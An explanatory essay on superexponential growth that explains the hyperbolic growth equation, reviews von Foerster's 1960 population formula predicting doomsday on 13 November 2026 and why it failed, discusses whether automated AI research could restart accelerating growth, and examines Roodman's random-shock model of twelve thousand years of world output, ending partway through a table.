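# Superexponential growth as a reason to take extreme futures seriously

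## What superexponential growth is and how the argument from it runs

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. A savings account that pays a fixed 2% a year grows exponentially. Its yearly gains get larger, but each doubling takes the same 35 years. If the bank raised the rate as the balance grew, each doubling would come sooner than the last, and the balance could eventually overtake any account with a fixed rate. Some real quantities have grown like this for very long periods. Roodman reported in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that world economic output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings perhaps took millennia.

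The simplest equation for superexponential growth reaches infinity on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues drew attention to this in 1960 with a curve for world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Several later writers have argued that a record of accelerating growth is evidence about the future even though the infinity is absurd. They think the possibility of a transformation too fast for human institutions to handle should be taken seriously, and that artificial intelligence (AI) is its most likely cause.

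### The growth equation

Let y be a quantity, such as the number of people, and dy/dt the speed at which it increases. Exponential growth means dy/dt = s·y with a constant s, which is 0.02 for growth of 2% a year. This kind of growth doesn't require the parts of the growing thing to affect each other. For example, two towns that each grow by 2% a year also grow by 2% when counted as one. But if the growth rate depends on size, people must affect each other somehow, perhaps by competing for land or by copying each other's inventions.

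Von Foerster's team allowed for such effects with a more general equation, which in Roodman's notation reads:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. The scale exponent, B, measures how strongly that rate depends on y. If B is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is negative, the rate falls as y grows. If B is positive, the rate rises as a power of y. This is hyperbolic growth, and its curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

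Each time y doubles, the growth rate s·y^B becomes 2^B times as high, so the next doubling takes only 2^(−B) times as long as the last. That is half as long with B = 1 and about 71% as long with B = 0.5. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant fraction, infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.

With B = 1 and a starting growth rate of 2%, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the next 6.25. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 50 years. The table compares this curve with steady 2% growth from the same starting level of 1.

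| Year | Level at a steady 2% | Level with B = 1 | Growth rate with B = 1 | Years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% | 25 |
| 37.5 | 2.1 | 4 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 43.75 | 2.4 | 8 | 16% | 6.25 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% | 1 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

For the first couple of decades, an observer with noisy data would struggle to tell the two curves apart. Most of the difference appears in the last few years, so the early part of such a curve is hard to use as a warning.

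Growth can be superexponential, with a percentage rate that rises without end, and still never reach infinity at a finite date. In double-exponential growth, for example, a quantity might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100,000,000 in equal periods, with the number of zeros doubling each time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simpler case in which growth is 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on. A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to establish hyperbolic growth, and one also needs grounds for thinking that the rate rises as a power of the quantity's level.

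### The time left

Where those grounds exist, a short rule gives the date of the infinity from two numbers. Consider y^(−B), which for B = 1 is just 1/y. Its rate of change is −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt, and putting in the growth equation for dy/dt leaves −s·B, a constant. So y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero after y^(−B)/(s·B) years. It can only be zero when y is infinite. Since the present growth rate is s·y^B, the expression simplifies to:

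time left = 1 / (growth rate × B)

The growth rate is expressed as a fraction per year, so 2% growth gives 1/0.02, or 50 years, with B = 1, as in the table, and 100 years with B = 0.5. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses the version with B = 1, where the growth rate is one divided by the time left. A population on that curve grows by a third of a percent a year with 300 years left, and by half a percent with 200 years left.

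The rule holds only if the growth equation is right, and any error in B changes the date. At 3% growth, the infinity is 83 years away if B is 0.4 and 56 years away if B is 0.6. The rule can also be used to check the equation, because if the equation is right, the time left must shrink by one year each year. Suppose that in the worked example growth were still 2% after 25 years, instead of 4%. The rule would again give 50 years, moving the date from year 50 to year 75. A date that keeps receding like this is a sign that growth has stopped being hyperbolic.

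### Why the infinity is not a forecast

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes the quantity will become infinite. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman retells a joke by Robert Solow, whose models of steady growth are standard in economics, that it is one thing to predict that a quantity will eventually pass any limit and another to predict that it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

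The equation must fail by that date, because something it leaves out will have become too large to ignore. For the world economy, Roodman suggests, this might be the time inventions take to spread, which hardly matters when growth is 1% a year but would matter a great deal at 1% an hour. It might also be changes in how much people consume and invest as the world changes around them, or the limit on how much usable energy the economy can draw from the sun and the earth's interior. When Roodman simulated an economy in which production depletes natural resources, output shot upward and then crashed to zero.

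A superexponential trend can break down long before its projected singularity. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette put the singularity for population and economic output at around 2052, but world population growth had already peaked about 80 years before that date. They took the singularity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, and thought the change had probably begun.

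A hyperbolic curve can still be useful even if it eventually stops fitting. Exponential curves also fail when an epidemic runs out of people to infect, but epidemiologists still use them for the early weeks. Ord argues similarly that a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may fit across an enormous range of levels, because so much of the growth happens in that time. Roodman points out that delays in the spread of inventions would rule out an infinite economy but still permit an extremely large one.

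### The argument in five steps

Once the literal infinity is gone, the case for taking extreme futures seriously rests on five claims:

1. The record is superexponential.
2. A feedback loop explains it.
3. The loop still works, or AI will restore it.
4. The loop runs long enough to change the world before a limit stops it.
5. Institutions cannot adapt in time.

The claim about the record can fail because the data are poor, a serious problem for anything before about 1800. It can also fail because several separate periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last, look much like one accelerating curve. For AI, the result also depends on the scale chosen. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Acceleration that appears on one reasonable scale but not another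 is weak evidence.

A good fit is more convincing when there is a causal explanation for it. The usual explanation is the spread of ideas: any number of farmers can use the same method of ploughing, whereas one farmer's use of a field keeps others off it. Roodman illustrates the effect with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the amount produced. After one generation there are two units of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Every input then rises by 4, to 6, and output rises to 36. After one more generation, output reaches 1,764. If technology stood still, output would go 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

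This step fails if the acceleration came mostly from outside the loop. Yakovenko fitted curves to 12,000 years of world population, which began growing much faster around 1700. He attributes this change to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. To the extent that fossil fuels caused the acceleration, growth depended on a stock that can run out, and the growth equation has no term for that.

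A real feedback loop can also stop. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas. Then, as more children survived, parents chose to have fewer. *The World Population Singularity* describes how the doubling time of world population, which had been shrinking, began to lengthen. An argument for future superexponential growth therefore needs a replacement for the link from output to population, and the proposed replacement is AI. If money can buy computers that do research, more output can again mean more researchers, even if people don't have more children.

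Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider this possibility for research on AI itself. An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation of AI capability caused by AI systems that improve AI systems. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Because developers can copy AI systems and run them side by side, automation could add the equivalent of millions more, according to a summary by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Those systems would help build better successors, and the effective workforce would grow again. Chan, Winter and colleagues treat the outcome as uncertain. Limits on computing hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could each stop or prevent an explosion, according to InfoCom's Greek news report on the paper, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια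 πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). A failed restoration might look like AI systems doing a large share of the research while progress continues at about its old pace.

How much a working loop matters depends on when it meets a limit. In the worked example, a limit that halts growth in year 40 leaves the quantity at 5 times its starting level, against 2.2 times under steady growth. That difference is considerable, but too small to count as a new epoch. If the limit takes hold a month or so before year 50, the quantity has grown about 500-fold. The argument therefore depends on the limits being distant, and past acceleration is very weak evidence that they are. Ord thinks one especially likely limit is a minimum generation time, which is the time one full turn of the loop takes. If every new AI system takes at least some weeks to build and train, growth may settle into a fast exponential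 long before the room for improvement runs out.

The claim about institutions depends on how fast they act relative to the growth. Suppose a law needs three years from first draft to enforcement. In the worked example, the quantity grows by 6% over those three years if the law is drafted in year 0, but quadruples if it is drafted in year 46. Yakovenko draws a similar contrast across history. Ten thousand years ago, population took thousands of years to grow appreciably, so hardly anyone noticed systematic change within a lifetime, whereas society now changes within less than a lifetime. But people did live through the twentieth century and built many new institutions during it. This step of the argument would fail if governments acted much faster than usual, or if they slowed the growth itself, for instance by limiting how quickly companies may automate research. It would also fail if the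 explosive quantity mattered less than expected. For example, a measure of computing efficiency might soar while factories, hospitals and armies changed at their usual pace.

### The weak and the strong conclusion

People draw two conclusions from these steps. The weak one is that extreme outcomes deserve some probability and some preparation. The strong one, which needs much more support, is that we should expect such outcomes.

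Roodman stops at the weak conclusion, although his preferred equation for world output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. He infers that the human trajectory is unstable and that the credible range of futures is wide, including both collapse and explosion. He calls his method an outside view, meaning a forecast from the statistical record that leaves out the particulars of the present case, and thinks it should inform other forecasts but not overrule them. Chan and colleagues also stop at the weak conclusion when they urge governments to understand and prepare for an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, states the strong conclusion in the title of a November 2026 post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the post in its references.

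If someone gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a 33% chance of holding. At 50% a step, the chance is 3%, and the steps must average about 87% for it to exceed 50%. So a person can find every step more likely than not and still reject the strong conclusion. The weak conclusion needs much less support, since a 3% chance of a transformation that no government could manage would justify a good deal of preparation.

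These products cover only the route through all five steps, but there are others. Ord notes that AI could be dangerous even if it only made AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, because a decade of progress would then happen every year. This route requires neither a record of superexponential growth nor a singularity. Refuting the argument from history therefore lowers the probability of an extreme future by an amount that depends on how much of that probability came from history. If "not impossible" were enough, it would justify preparing for almost anything, so defenders of the weak conclusion also need some evidence that the loop could run again and that the limits on it are not already close.

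## World population and the doomsday date of 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published an equation for world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, had worked it out with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. But the equation fitted two thousand years of population estimates, and for about two decades it predicted population better than conventional forecasts did. Now that the date has passed, it is fairly clear which step of the argument from superexponential growth failed, and when someone could have noticed.

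### Coalitions against nature

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until competition for food stops them. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) accepted this for animals that can't communicate but thought people might be an exception. People who communicate can form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at producing food and protecting its members from hazards. In the extreme case, all of humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature. The growth rate would then rise with population instead of falling.

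The three authors made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a constant to estimate from the data. This is the growth equation from the previous section with B = 1/k. They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, checked that these were independent of each other, and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. With t as the year, the result was:

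N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

An exponent of 0.99 means a B of about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. The date 2026.87 falls on about 13 November, but its margin of error was 5.5 years either way. Even that margin was too narrow for a forecast, because it allows for scatter in the old estimates but not for the chance that the equation stops being right.

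Von Foerster and colleagues were also reassured that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is correct in calendar time, but their forecast covered more doublings of population than their data did. On their own curve, population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and would double five more times before the end of 2024.

### Shorter and shorter doublings

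News reports often call the model exponential. UA.News did so in *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), published when the date arrived. The Albanian fact-checkers at Faktoje (2024) rightly rejected the doomsday claim but also described the population as growing exponentially and "doubling every year". Exponential growth can't produce a doomsday date. Three billion people in 1960, growing by a steady 2% a year, would have become about 11 billion by 2026.

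On the 1960 curve, each doubling takes about half of the time left until the singularity:

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−1/0.99)) × time left ≈ 0.503 × time left

(An online scan of the paper shows 0.445 here, which doesn't follow from the paper's equations.) A doubling therefore takes about 1,020 years from the year 0, 265 from 1500, 64 from 1900, 34 from 1960 and 3.5 from 2020.

### The formula against the record

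The table compares the formula with United Nations (UN) estimates, in billions of people. The growth rates are yearly averages over the preceding ten years.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Growth in the formula | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
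| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

The formula was too low for more than thirty years, by as much as 13% in the mid-1970s, before population fell behind it around 1993. Even so, the economist Javier Birchenall writes that it was consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. His October 2026 essay in *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

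But the acceleration ended soon after the paper came out. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". World population growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

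The formula could look accurate for another thirty years because it describes the number of people, which a slower growth rate takes time to affect. In 1963 the formula's growth rate was only about 1.6%, below the actual rate, so the actual population was pulling ahead of the curve. Over the next thirty years the actual rate fell and the formula's rose, but the gap in population kept widening until the mid-1970s, when the formula's rate overtook the actual one. The curve then took nearly two more decades to catch up, and it crossed the actual population around 1993.

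The time-left rule from the previous section would have given an earlier warning. Applied to the average growth of each decade, the rule gives a singularity in about 2014 for an observer in 1965 and 2029 for one in 1975, both close to the original date. The predicted date then moves to 2040 for an observer in 1985, 2063 for one in 1995 and about 2100 for one in 2015. From 1975 onwards, the date receded by at least a year for every year that passed.

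### What the critics said

Letters to *Science* in 1961 called the paper ridiculous and plainly absurd. The authors firmly defended their mathematics and conclusions in reply, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Apocalipsa* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern, drawing on archives, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster wrote these replies alone. Von Foerster sent a withering rebuttal to one letter, then learned that its writer had been joking and had to revise the rebuttal at the last minute.

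The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts one objection, that the doubling time can't fall below the nine months a baby takes to develop. This is correct but too loose a limit to help much, because the formula's doubling time only reaches nine months in the spring of 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion. The number of children women can have sets a tighter limit. A country with 50 births a year for every 1,000 people, about as high as national birth rates go, and only 10 deaths would grow by 4% a year. The formula's growth rate passes 4% in 2002. So the formula was bound to fail by about the turn of the century for biological reasons, but these don't explain why growth began to slow in the 1960s.

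The statistician Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". On population size, he was wrong by about three decades. The authors published another reply that year, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". To demographers, a projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper mixed the two. Its subtitle made the date conditional on growth continuing as before, but in the text the authors expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

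Judging by their titles, later reassessments favoured the formula. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists a 1975 piece by the mathematician James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. The second title was accurate, since the UN now estimates that population was about 8% above the formula in 1987. But the lead had shrunk from about 13% in 1975, and by 1987 growth was well below the rate the formula required.

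### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer modeled the feedback between population and technology more exactly. He assumed that land is fixed, so each additional farmer adds less food than the last. Better technology raises the food supply, and people living close to subsistence respond by raising more children, until food per person falls back to its earlier level. If land accounts for a third of the value of production, technology that is 1% better eventually supports 3% more people.

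Now suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and that anyone can copy an invention. Twice as many people will then produce twice as many inventions a year. With g as the rate of invention per person:

growth rate of technology = g × N

growth rate of population = (g / land's share) × N

The second line is the growth equation with B = 1, almost exactly the value from the 1960 fit. Kremer's version is more useful than the coalition explanation because it divides the loop into links that researchers can check separately: people have ideas, ideas raise food production, and more food supports more people.

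It also makes a prediction about places. Around 10,000 BCE, as the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another and from the joined landmass of Eurasia and Africa. If these regions started with similar technology, the ones with more land, and hence more people, should have advanced faster.

Kremer compared these regions around 1500, just before Europeans brought most of them back into contact. Eurasia and Africa together had nearly 5 people per square kilometre and the most advanced technology. The Americas had cities and agriculture, with about 0.4 people per square kilometre, and Australia had about 0.03. Estimates of Tasmania's density overlap with Australia's, but its technology was simpler. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

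The model predicts this order, and because the test doesn't use the shape of the population curve, it adds evidence that another good fit to the curve would not. But five regions are very few, and they also differed in climate and in which local plants and animals farmers could domesticate. A large continent is more likely to have useful species whether or not more people have more ideas, so the test can't fully separate the two explanations.

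### From food to income

The loop requires extra food to lead to extra people, and during the twentieth century it stopped doing so in most of the world. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and birth rates fall decades later.

A country with 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every 1,000 people grows by 0.2% a year. If deaths drop to 10 while births stay at 40, growth rises to 3%. If births later drop to 15, growth falls to 0.5%. An observer who sees only the period before births drop would see the growth rate keep rising.

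Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, attributes the strong population growth of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality, especially among children. As he says in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, growth couldn't keep accelerating this way once child mortality was low, because a country can make that gain only once.

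If birth rates had stayed high, population would have kept growing exponentially at a few percent a year. Birth rates fell because parents wanted smaller families, as more of their children survived, schooling made each child more expensive, and women had more access to paid work. Women also had more access to contraception, which made it easier to limit family size.

The rest of Kremer's loop continued. People still had ideas, and ideas still raised production, but the gains went into higher income per person instead of more people. Kremer allowed for this by letting population growth fall once incomes are high enough. World output had accelerated over the same long period, and may also have depended on the link from higher production to more people.

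Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted to break this link deliberately. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would work like a thermostat to hold population at a chosen level. They calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion being discussed at the time.

The Week notes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer and partly because there are so many young adults to have children. Some governments, most notably China's, used coercion to reduce births, but birth rates also fell in many countries where parents were free to choose. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere want about two children, and thinks humanity evidently had the peoplo-stat built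 in.

Von Foerster may have hoped for something like this. In the archives, MacEachern found a letter to von Foerster from a Nova Scotia woman who had read about the paper while facing an unwanted pregnancy. She wrote that overpopulation would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. MacEachern suggests that von Foerster may have been betting on women's freedom all along, though the paper doesn't make this clear.

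### A new fit and a peak in 2030

The claim that the hyperbola fits two thousand years of history has also weakened. In the long record that Yakovenko fitted, growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, and so slow that population took nearly 3,000 years to triple. Growth then accelerated gradually, but the curve that fits the data up to 1700 gives only 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number, and reaches infinity in the year 3130. Only the data since 1700 yield a hyperbola that reaches infinity near the present, in 2030.

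This undermines the 1960 paper's claim that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110. On Yakovenko's fit, a forecaster in 1700 would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. Birchenall gives an example of the opposite error, in which someone in 200 BCE extends the trend from the Neolithic period and expects today's population by the year 1000. Such results depend heavily on the period and the estimates of ancient population chosen.

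The 1960 formula also does badly when run backwards. For 10,000 BCE it gives about 16 million people, while Yakovenko's data give 4.5 million. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot noted, with some amusement, that it puts a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Yakovenko's results are partly compatible with Kremer's mechanism. In his equation, the growth rate has a constant part and a part that rises with population, and the second part would have been too small to notice when only a few million people were alive. The change around 1700 is harder to reconcile, because the yearly increase in population became about four times as large and nothing in Kremer's loop produces such a jump. The fossil fuels that Yakovenko credits could have caused it, though better farming and medicine might also have contributed.

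For the years close to the singularity, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a curve that stays finite:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

C is about 263 billion person-years. Long before 2030, the 32 makes hardly any difference and the curve is almost a hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 dominates, and the curve peaks that year at 8.23 billion people before falling to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The data support the slowdown in this curve well, but not the steep fall afterwards. The formula depends only on the distance from 2030, so it has population falling after that year exactly as it rose before. Yakovenko compared it with a curve by the physicist Sergei Kapitza, in which population levels off without falling. He rejected Kapitza's curve because it requires the yearly increase to peak at the date of the singularity, and the increase was already shrinking. But this rules out only one of many curves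 that level off.

There are other reasons to doubt an imminent peak. Popular Science puts the world's population at around 8.3 billion, already above Yakovenko's maximum, although he fitted World Bank figures that are slightly lower than the UN's. To reach 5.82 billion by 2062, the population would have to shrink by an average of 1.1% a year, which is faster than Japan's natural decrease of 0.77%. Yakovenko accepts that the peak could come a decade or two later than 2030. The UN expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly to about 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026). Neither forecast includes further hyperbolic growth.

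### When the date arrived

At a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna marking 13 November 2026, researchers debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse (*Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, Hindustan Times, 2026). Others had used the 1960 warning to support quite different causes. In 1963 a chemical industry witness cited it before a Canadian parliamentary committee to argue for pesticides. In 1971 it came up in an abortion case at the US Supreme Court, as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to want more births.

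Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a passing demographic change as a universal law. He warns against making the same mistake with falling birth rates. As a parody, he extended Japan's rate of natural decrease to the whole world and announced that the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. With ordinary compounding from today's population, about two million people would still be alive on that date. He also says that current progress in AI may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth.

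Ediev views the model more favorably. He thinks its close fit may reflect a real feedback, in which larger populations produced more knowledge and better survival, even though this couldn't sustain the acceleration indefinitely. The two views are compatible. Together they suggest that two thousand years of data could support the claim that growth had depended on population, but couldn't show that prosperity would always lead to more children, because for most of that time few people had been prosperous enough to test this.

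Better evidence on that point existed in 1960. Birth rates in much of Europe had been falling since the nineteenth century, as incomes rose. World totals largely hid this because population was growing so quickly elsewhere. A forecaster who looked at the richest countries separately would have had good reason to doubt that the loop would continue as other countries grew richer. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" made its date conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", and the countries that had changed most were already failing to meet that condition.

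## Twelve thousand years of world output in one equation

World population stopped following a hyperbola in the 1960s, but incomes kept rising. Perhaps population was the wrong thing to measure, and total output is still accelerating. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving), tested this in a paper he finished in June 2020 and posted to a preprint server in May 2026. He fitted one equation to twelve thousand years of gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year.

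### Where the data come from

GWP is population multiplied by average income. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman takes a population of 4 million from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He multiplies this by the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, $400 a year, to get $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. In 2019, 7.6 billion people with an average income of about $9,700 produced $73.6 trillion, or 46,000 times as much.

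Maddison also estimated average income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and for many later dates. Roodman fills the early gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This gets some episodes backwards. Incomes in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, but in his series world income per person drops from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Such errors barely affect total output, because most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800 and GWP mostly followed population. For the same reason, nearly all the evidence the series adds to the population record comes from the last two centuries.

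The ancient figures are very uncertain, so Roodman gives the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest. His preferred series has 36 observations, only one per decade after 1950. Yearly figures contain booms and recessions, and since an unusually good year tends to precede a weaker one, they can make growth appear to slow when output is high.

### Adding random shocks

The growth equation from the first section gives a smooth curve, but plagues, wars and lucky inventions have pushed the world economy off any smooth path. Informally, Roodman's version is:

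growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is GWP, and s and B have the same meaning as before. The constant δ covers steady losses, such as machines that wear out and skills that people forget. The exact equation is:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dW is a random shock over an instant of time. The shocks are independent, and σ scales their size. Roodman chose the square-root term mainly because it makes the equation solvable. But B then controls both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, so the model may give a wrong estimate of how random history has been.

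Shocks to output have lasting effects. If a plague halves output and B is 0.55, the growth rate also falls by about a third, and the economy stays behind for a long time. It would be easier to draw the best smooth curve through the data and treat every miss as an error, but that would assume the economy returns to the curve by the next observation.

Kremer had partly dealt with this in 1993 by predicting each population figure from the one before it. However, his method applies the same formula to a gap of 5,000 years as to a gap of ten, and a formula that is right for ten-year steps can't be exactly right for much longer ones. Roodman tested both methods on simulated histories with a known B. His estimates typically missed by 0.05 and Kremer's by 0.14. This is a good reason to trust Roodman's method if the equation is true, but it isn't evidence for the equation.

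Roodman also hoped that shocks would make the infinity less certain. In the smooth equation, Y^(−B) falls steadily to zero, where output is infinite. With shocks, it drifts unevenly towards zero, so it can reach zero early or late, and with enough bad luck it might never do so. Roodman plots simulated histories that all begin in 10,000 BCE. Output explodes before 3000 BCE in one of them, and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others.

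### The estimates

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. In simulations that start from actual 2019 output, half of the futures explode by 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either way, which doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the equation has the right form. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, restates the forecast as a 50% chance that GWP will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

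The table shows how the results depend on which observations Roodman includes.

| Data | B | Median explosion year | Chance of no explosion after 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 × 10^-70 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly values after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4 × 10^-154 |
| From 1 million BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 × 10^-44 |
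| From 1 million BCE, yearly values after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 5 × 10^-139 |

All four versions have an explosion this century. Errors in the ancient figures also make little difference. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less and less, the median explosion year moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising them by corresponding factors moved it to 2043.

The choice of what to measure matters more. The same equation explodes in a median year of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, when fitted to world population. It explodes in 2028 when fitted to world income per person, and in 2065 when fitted to income per person in France, which Roodman uses as a stand-in for the richest economies. He thinks the equation suits GWP best, because people reinvest output in the things that produce more output, whereas income per person is only a ratio. The income fits are also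 poor. If the simulations of world income per person begin in 10,000 BCE, the median one explodes before 6600 BCE. So the equation describes GWP tolerably well, but not population or income per person, which he multiplied to calculate GWP.

### What a probability of 10^-69 means

The fitted model gives a probability of about 10^-69 that output never explodes. That figure follows mostly from which futures the equation allows, so it is weaker evidence for an explosion than it seems.

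With a positive B and a little depreciation, the model has only two long-run outcomes. Output explodes if it is above a certain threshold and decays towards zero if it is below. Steady growth of 2% or 3% a year isn't a possible long-run outcome. On Roodman's estimates, the threshold is about $69 million a year, enough to support about 170,000 people at subsistence. To avoid an explosion, the world economy would have to shrink to about a millionth of its present size, far below where it was in 10,000 BCE. The 10^-69 is roughly the chance that shocks like those of the past twelve thousand years would shrink it that far.

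Roodman tested his model against constant growth and decisively rejected constant growth. But that test only rules out a single average growth rate for all twelve thousand years, which hardly anyone believes in. He didn't fit a more serious alternative, a model in which growth accelerated for a long time and then became steady.

The exponent of −69 isn't reliable even if the model is true. Its value in the table ranges from −44 to −154, depending on the data, and the standard error of the preferred figure is about fifty times the figure. The model's results for the distant past are just as unreliable. If the simulations start in 10,000 BCE, the chance that output never explodes is about one in six billion. If Roodman adds three earlier estimates and starts a million years ago, the chance is 61%.

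More importantly, the probability that the model is wrong is much larger than any of these numbers. Even if someone were 99.9% sure that the equation is right, which would be absurdly confident, the remaining 0.1% would be 10^66 times as large as 10^-69. So the figure is useful for understanding the equation, but not as a forecast.

### How well the equation fits

In Roodman's main result on fit, actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because he chose the parameters to match this history, so it should run near the middle. The observations also aren't independent, since an economy near the median in the year 1000 will probably still be fairly near it in 1100.

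In a stricter test, he fitted the model only to the data before each observation and then checked where that observation fell among the simulated outcomes. Actual output in 1820 was higher than about 95% of the outcomes simulated from data up to 1700. Output was above the 90th percentile again in 1870 and 1913. The percentiles fell steadily from 1960, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. If the equation were right, high and low values would be mixed at random. A related test for runs of high or low values, on the model fitted to all the data, gives odds of less than 1 in 100 that they are due to chance.

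The time-left rule gives a rough version of the same result for recent decades, if we ignore shocks and depreciation. In 2019, an explosion in 2047 was 28 years away, so with B at 0.55, the growth rate should have been 1/(28 × 0.55), or about 6.5%. World output actually grew by 2.9% that year. An explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 8.7% in 2026.

The next table extends this check back to 1950, using Roodman's data. The second column is s·Y^B at the middle of each decade. The last column is the date of infinity that the time-left rule gives for the observed growth. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

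| Decade | Growth in the equation | Actual growth | Date of infinity at actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s | 1.9% | 4.6% | 1995 |
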